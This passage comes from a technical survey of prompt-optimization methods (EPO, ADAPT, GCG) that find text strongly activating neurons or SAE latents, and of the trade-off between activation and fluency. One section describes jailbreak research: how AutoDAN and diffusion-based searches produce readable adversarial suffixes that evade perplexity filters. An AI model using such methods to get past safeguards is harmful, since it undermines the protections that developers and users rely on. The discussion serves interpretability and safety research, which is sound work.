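The best value of λ depends on the feature and on how fluent the text needs to be, so Thompson and colleagues had no reliable rule for choosing it in advance. EPO therefore uses eight values from 0.1 to 10, each about 1.9 times the one before. In every round, it selects the best-scoring prompt for each value from a common pool of 256 altered copies. The same prompt can be selected for several values. When the researchers required a different prompt for each value, the search did substantially worse.

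The result is a trade-off curve, or Pareto frontier, a set of prompts in which none beats another on both activation and cross-entropy. As an example, the table takes four prompts from the curve for the layer 2 neuron that "OPLE COURT) st Additional" strongly activates, and scores them under four of the eight weights.

| Prompt | Activation | Cross-entropy | λ = 10 | λ = 1.39 | λ = 0.72 | λ = 0.1 |
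|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRC) and other discoursing members held a meeting | −0.05 | 3.75 | −37.5 | −5.3 | −2.7 | −0.4 |
| HRC) and other discoursing agencies. In Chap | 2.59 | 4.40 | −41.4 | −3.5 | −0.6 | 2.1 |
| Record Company) and other discoursing folkspackage… | 5.89 | 7.63 | −70.4 | −4.7 | 0.4 | 5.1 |
| OPLE COURT) st Additional Attours… | 6.71 | 11.96 | −112.9 | −9.9 | −1.9 | 5.5 |

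A different prompt scores best in each column. The best prompt under the heaviest readability weight doesn't activate the neuron at all, and the best under the lightest is the gibberish one.

Requiring fluency greatly reduces this neuron's activation. The best prompt with a perplexity below 100 has an activation of 2.59 at a perplexity of 82, compared with 6.71 at about 157,000. But the third prompt reaches 88% of the highest activation at a perplexity of about 2,000, and getting the last 12% takes a 76-fold increase in perplexity. The most fluent text doesn't help much with interpretation either, since few readers could say what the neuron does after seeing "discoursing agencies. In Chap".

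Other neurons have very different curves. Thompson and colleagues ran EPO once on each of six:

| Layer | Best activation below perplexity 100 | Best activation overall | Share kept | Perplexity of the best overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.59 | 6.71 | 39% | 156,520 |
| 7 | 0.22 | 3.41 | 6% | 3,100 |
| 12 | 4.95 | 6.78 | 73% | 14,559 |
| 17 | 3.03 | 3.62 | 84% | 7,854 |
| 22 | 2.60 | 5.41 | 48% | 1,666 |
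| 27 | 3.02 | 4.59 | 66% | 1,559 |

The percentages are rough, because results vary a lot between runs and the cutoff of 100 is arbitrary. For the neuron in layer 7, a prompt that begins "The reason why Dadaab was created initially" has an activation of 1.98 and a perplexity of 112. Raising the cutoff slightly to include this prompt would increase the neuron's share from 6% to 58%. A researcher who saw only the best prompt under one cutoff could not notice this, which is a good reason to report the whole curve.

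The effect of a given λ also depends on the scale of the target. Thompson and colleagues warn that their settings suit targets on roughly the same scale as cross-entropy. Suppose a latent's activation can reach 100. At λ = 1, lowering the prompt's cross-entropy from 12 nats to 4 adds only 8 to the objective, so the search will favor the less fluent prompt if the fluent one loses more than 8% of that activation. For a neuron that never exceeds 7, the same gain in fluency would outweigh losing the entire activation.

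The model that measures cross-entropy can differ from the model under study, as long as both use the same tokens. Thompson and colleagues found that larger models measure fluency better, in that people understand the resulting prompts more easily. In the published experiments, they used Pythia-12B both as the model under study and to measure cross-entropy.

### Larger moves

A penalty changes which prompts score well, but the search still moves one token at a time and gets stuck in local optima. Graham and colleagues tried to fix this by periodically giving the prompts to another model, which can change many tokens at once.

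In their first method, EPO-Assist, the other model is GPT-4o. Every 50 rounds, it receives EPO's current prompts ranked by activation and writes new ones, which must include grammatical paraphrases of the best. EPO then continues from the new prompts. GPT-4o isn't given a description of the latent, so it has to infer from the ranking what the successful prompts have in common.

EPO-Inpainting uses LLaDA, a diffusion language model trained to restore text in which random tokens have been hidden. LLaDA can therefore fill a gap using the words on both sides, whereas an ordinary language model predicts each token from the ones before it. In a 36-token prompt, EPO-Inpainting leaves 9 important tokens and about 7 random ones in place, and LLaDA rewrites the remaining 20 in one move. The random tokens help preserve the grammatical structure.

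Neither EPO-Assist nor EPO-Inpainting clearly beats plain EPO on latents. EPO-Assist did better than plain EPO on 57% of them (95% confidence interval 47.4% to 66.3%), and EPO-Inpainting did better about as often. Both did best on latents that respond to many different words, presumably because a model that identifies a theme can generate more examples of it.

EPO-Assist's advantage is clearer when the target is a word at the end of a short story. About 76% of its sentences fell within the benchmark's fluency bounds of 3 to 9 nats, compared with 40% of plain EPO's. Within those bounds, it shifted the prediction further than plain EPO on 68.8% of stories. GPT-4o working alone beat EPO-Assist on 83.3%, but its instructions named the target word, unlike those in EPO-Assist.

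Graham and colleagues also tried a smaller helper, GPT-4o-mini, which prioritized fluency and made less use of the prompts it was supposed to improve. Its sentences had a mean cross-entropy of 5.38 nats, compared with 8.46 for GPT-4o's, but were slightly less effective, with an average shift of 1.71 compared with 2.18. When only sentences within the fluency bounds counted, the smaller helper won 60% of the time because more of its sentences qualified.

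Some of the fluent prompts did correct mistaken ideas about latents. For one latent, the strongest examples in a text corpus suggested that it responds to recent celebrities, but the EPO-based methods got higher activations with famous people from the past. Another latent had a misleading description on Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogs SAE latents. GPT-4o relied on it and wrote prompts about the wrong thing, while the EPO-based prompts showed that the latent mostly responds to the number "1". These cases show the value of optimizing against the latent itself, but not that fluency was necessary, since an unreadable string full of 1s would have shown the same thing.

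### Fluent starts and a late penalty

ADAPT, the method from Cardoso and colleagues, starts with text to which the model assigns high probability and applies pressure toward fluency late in the search, whereas EPO usually starts with random tokens and applies that pressure from the first round.

ADAPT builds its starting prompts much as BEAST does, by adding tokens that Gemma predicts. Unlike BEAST, it inserts some of the new tokens in the middle of the prompt, because it measures the activation at the last token and adding to the end changes which token is last. If a latent responded only to the word "foo", a search that could only add to the end would keep producing "foo foo foo", even if a single "foo" with better text before it would activate the latent more strongly.

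The main search keeps three groups of prompts separate so that variations of one early success don't take over. The weight of the fluency penalty rises along an S-shaped curve:

λ(t) = λ_max / (1 + e^(−s × (t − t_mid)))

Here t is the round number, t_mid is the round in which the weight reaches half its maximum, and s controls how suddenly the weight rises. Cardoso and colleagues set λ_max to 3 and ran 25 rounds. With illustrative values of t_mid = 12 and s = 0.5, the weight would be 0.007 at the start, 1.5 in round 12 and almost exactly 3 in round 25. The search can therefore look for the latent's trigger first, and the penalty can improve the surrounding text afterward. Finally, ADAPT returns the surviving prompt with the highest activation, regardless of its fluency.

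Cardoso and colleagues added a fixed fluency penalty to GCG, with weights of 0.3, 1, 3 and 9, and tested it on 50 latents that they had chosen to be difficult. Higher weights lowered the activations across the whole set. A penalty could never raise the activation found by a perfect search, which would already return the maximum without one. It might help an imperfect search that tends to get stuck among gibberish, by steering it away, but the experiment suggests that a fixed penalty doesn't.

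Thompson and colleagues think EPO's range of weights and its restarts both help the search. A prompt that scores best under one weight can produce a variant that scores best under another, so the fluent prompts may help the search move on when an unreadable prompt is stuck. Nobody seems to have tested the range of weights separately from the restarts.

### Two comparisons with opposite winners

EPO won on most latents in the comparison by Graham and colleagues, but GCG won on most in the one by Cardoso and colleagues. The acceptance rule is only one of many differences between the two.

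| | Graham and colleagues | Cardoso and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Latents | 102 from Gemma | 486 from Gemma |
| Prompts that count | cross-entropy of 3 to 9 nats | all |
| Where they measure activation | the token with the highest activation | the last token |
| Prompt length | 36 tokens | 10 for GCG, 8 to 15 for EPO |
| Rounds | 150 | 50 |
| EPO | three starts, 8 prompts each | one population of 6 prompts |
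| GCG | one prompt per start | 6 independent prompts |
| Winner | EPO, on 92.4% | GCG, on 63.2% |

The full benchmark has 205 latents from two models, but the 92.4% comes from only the 102 Gemma latents. GCG produced a prompt within the fluency bounds for just 80 of these, so the comparison covers about 80 latents. Only 124 of GCG's 306 prompts met the bounds, so the comparison often had to use whichever GCG prompts happened to qualify.

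The fluency bounds can't fully explain EPO's advantage over GCG. When Graham and colleagues counted all prompts, EPO's still averaged 3.33 times the activation of the strongest corpus example, compared with 2.18 times for GCG's. A fluency penalty shouldn't increase raw activation, so the difference probably comes from how much searching each method did.

They treated GCG as EPO with a population of one. If each prompt produced the same number of altered copies, EPO tested eight times as many candidates per round. Cardoso and colleagues made the comparison fairer by giving both methods six prompts with 32 copies each, but the methods used those prompts differently. For GCG, they ran six separate searches and reported the best. In EPO, the six prompts competed and soon became minor variations of one. If the final activations of independent runs followed a bell curve, the best of six would on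 average be 1.27 standard deviations above the mean. Cardoso and colleagues acknowledge this, and liken EPO to a single GCG run that puts extra effort into fluent variations.

The result also depends on how success is measured. Graham and colleagues repeated their comparison using the average activation over all tokens in the prompt as both the target and the score. With the same fluency bounds, GCG now beat EPO on 68.4% of latents. They mention a cluster of GCG prompts with high average activation and fairly low cross-entropy. Repetition could produce both, since a trigger that appears many times raises the average and becomes easier to predict, but they don't describe these prompts. They prefer the highest activation as a target, partly because the corpus examples they compare with were chosen by highest activation.

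Neither result therefore shows how much a fluency penalty helps or hurts. The experiment with fixed penalties on GCG is better evidence, because it changed only the penalty. To compare the algorithms themselves, researchers could give them the same latents, the same number of independent starts and the same number of measured prompts, then plot the best activation at every level of cross-entropy. GCG might well find higher activations among unreadable prompts, and EPO among fluent ones.

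### Whether the penalty helps a reader

Interpretability researchers want to understand the feature, and activation and cross-entropy are both proxies for that. Cardoso and colleagues collected ratings that are the most direct evidence on whether fluency helps researchers understand it. For each of the 60 latents, the raters saw one prompt from GCG, one from GCG with a fixed penalty of λ = 1, and one from ADAPT, in random order.

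Raters used a five-point scale to score how clearly a prompt displayed the latent's pattern. A score of 3 meant that a rater could see the pattern only with the help of the other material. A 4 meant that the pattern was present in a different form, such as another language. Agreement between raters was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.65, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. Some disagreement is natural when a latent's pattern is hard to put into words.

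The fixed penalty made no significant difference to the ratings for GCG, which had nearly the same distribution with and without it, though slightly fewer scores were extreme with the penalty. Activation mattered more, and its correlation of 0.645 with the ratings for plain GCG corresponds to about 42% of their variance. ADAPT's prompts were rated best by a clear margin.

The late fluency penalty may not explain ADAPT's better ratings, because ADAPT also starts from model-written text, proposes likely tokens, keeps separate groups and reaches higher activations than GCG. Higher activation goes with better ratings, so ADAPT should have come out ahead even if fluency had no effect. Comparing ADAPT with a version that has no penalty would be a much better test.

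The failure of the fixed penalty is hard to interpret for a different reason. Fifty of the 60 latents came from the last three of the study's six layers, and latents in later layers of Gemma typically have much higher activations. A weight of 1 may have been too small in those layers to make the prompts noticeably more fluent. If so, the raters were comparing two sets of gibberish. The cross-entropies of the two sets would show whether this happened.

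The raters also knew what each latent was supposed to respond to. Fluent text might help more when the reader has to guess the pattern, because the words around a trigger show how it is used. Researchers could test this by showing people only the prompts, asking them what the latent does, and measuring how well their answers predict its activation on new text. Fluent prompts that suggest the wrong explanation would score poorly on such a test.

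Graham and colleagues collected ratings of how natural story sentences sounded. The average ratings were very consistent and had a rank correlation of 0.94 with negative cross-entropy, which supports cross-entropy as a measure of fluency. But nobody asked the raters what a latent responds to, and the ratings from Cardoso and colleagues are a reason to doubt that fluency measures interpretability.

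### The same trade-off in attacks

Jailbreak researchers ran into the conflict between fluency and effect earlier. Jain and colleagues (2023) found that, with a perplexity term in its objective, GCG couldn't keep perplexity low and still attack successfully. *AutoDAN* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) varied the weight of such a term and also found no setting at which GCG produced suffixes that were both readable and effective.

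Part of the problem was the shortlist of candidate tokens. When Zhu and colleagues ranked tokens only by the attack's gradient, almost none of the top candidates fit the preceding text, so a search that measures fluency only after shortlisting has few readable options. Their method considers fluency both when shortlisting tokens and when choosing among them, and it produced readable suffixes that worked as jailbreaks. EPO also includes the fluency penalty in the gradient it uses for shortlisting, but that gradient only roughly estimates the effect of each token swap. ADAPT avoids the problem in half of its rounds, on average, by taking candidates directly from the model's predictions.

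Zhu and colleagues also point out that some positions leave much more freedom than others. Hundreds of continuations make sense after "by", but "ing" is one of very few that make sense after "by garden". A search that uses the model's probabilities can adapt to this. Where one token is much more likely than the rest, its probability outweighs a small gain in the target objective, and where many tokens are equally likely, the objective determines the choice. An activation maximizer could likewise place a latent's trigger where many words would fit and choose the other tokens to keep the sentence grammatical.

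*Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (Turbal, Metevier and colleagues, 2026) reports that enforcing coherence often makes attacks fail against well-defended models. It also reports that attacks that stay coherent often change the meaning of the request, so the model answers a question the attacker didn't ask. Their method uses a diffusion language model to propose tokens, and they report a high success rate with low perplexity, so the trade-off between coherence and attack success partly reflects the limits of earlier searches.

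A search for an activation maximizer can't change its target in this way, because it measures the chosen latent directly. But a strong readability penalty, like a strict acceptance rule, can keep the search from finding misspelled or foreign-language triggers. The resulting prompt then does activate the latent, but it isn't representative of what the latent responds to.

### Text that is fluent only to a model

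A search with a fluency penalty can find text that scores well without being readable. Thompson and Sklar (2024) found in *FLRT* that attacks optimized for low perplexity could still look like nonsense to people or repeat the same tokens. Both had helped design EPO, which uses the same kind of penalty.

Perplexity can rank texts badly even when nobody optimizes for it. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) uses OLMo2-13B to measure the perplexity of several continuations written by another model. A text made up of repetitions and a text with very simple words and sentences have among the lowest perplexities. A well-formed continuation that uses the word "carrot" to describe a sound has the highest. One unexpected word affects perplexity more in a short text, and activation maximizers are often only ten or twelve tokens long.

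One response is to reward variety as well. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) proposes a score for written explanations:

fluency-diversity rate = D² / ln(perplexity)

D is the share of two-word sequences in the text that are distinct, and the logarithm of perplexity is cross-entropy. Suppose we apply the score to twelve-token prompts, counting pairs of neighboring tokens instead of words. An ordinary phrase with no repeated pairs and a cross-entropy of 3.7 nats scores 1 / 3.7, or 0.27. A prompt that repeats one token has only one distinct pair out of eleven, so it scores 0.008 even with a cross-entropy of only 1 nat, and it no longer ranks first. But an unreadable string with no repeated pairs and a cross-entropy of 12 nats scores 0.083, ten times as much as the repetition, even though the repetition would be the right answer for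 a latent that responds to repeated words.

The correlation of 0.94 is somewhat reassuring because three quarters of the rated sentences came from searches that had cross-entropy in their objective, and the measure still tracked people's ratings. It might not under a heavier penalty or in a longer search, since the sentences that Graham and colleagues tested weren't optimized for low cross-entropy alone. Using a second language model as judge would make it harder to exploit the peculiarities of one model, but a repeated word would be easy for both models to predict.

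### What interpretability can borrow

Search tools have carried over from attack research to work on feature-activating prompts better than anything else has. EPO came from GCG, and ADAPT's use of starting prompts written by a model comes from BEAST, which was also an attack. Diffusion models appeared in both fields within about a year of each other. The tools are also used for other purposes. *Shaping the Document, Not the Model* (2026) searches for a suffix to add to a document so that a model answers questions from the document when it conflicts with what the model learned in training.

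Computing time limits how much researchers can borrow from jailbreak methods. Cardoso and colleagues note that an attacker can justify hours of computing for one prompt that works in many situations, whereas every latent needs its own search. Their runs took about 80 seconds each on one graphics card, so covering all 16,384 latents of a single Gemma SAE would take about 15 days. A method that calls a large model at every step could take far longer. EPO-Inpainting and EPO-Assist are more practical because they call their helper models only every 15 or 50 rounds.

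The warning about gaming perplexity applies equally here, because perplexity is calculated the same way and the search is again rewarded for lowering it. If anything, the warning matters more in interpretability, where a researcher can mistake a strange but low-perplexity string for natural text.

Attackers and interpretability researchers both face a trade-off between fluency and effect. An attacker needs only one string that is effective and fluent enough, so a single weight on the fluency term can suffice. A researcher can learn from the whole curve of activation against fluency. If a latent's activation hardly falls as the prompts become ordinary, its main trigger probably occurs in normal text. If activation collapses, as it does for the layer 7 neuron below a perplexity of 100, the strongest prompts may depend on combinations that rarely occur, or the search may have missed a fluent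 alternative. Several independent runs would help distinguish these two explanations.

Attackers want fluency to get past a filter, and that reason applies least to feature-activating prompts. There is also no sign in the ratings that a fixed penalty makes prompts easier to interpret. As with an acceptance rule, fluency matters mainly to a researcher who studies what a feature does in normal use. Someone who wants to know everything the feature responds to is better off starting without a penalty, and can then raise its weight to see which odd tokens disappear without lowering the activation.
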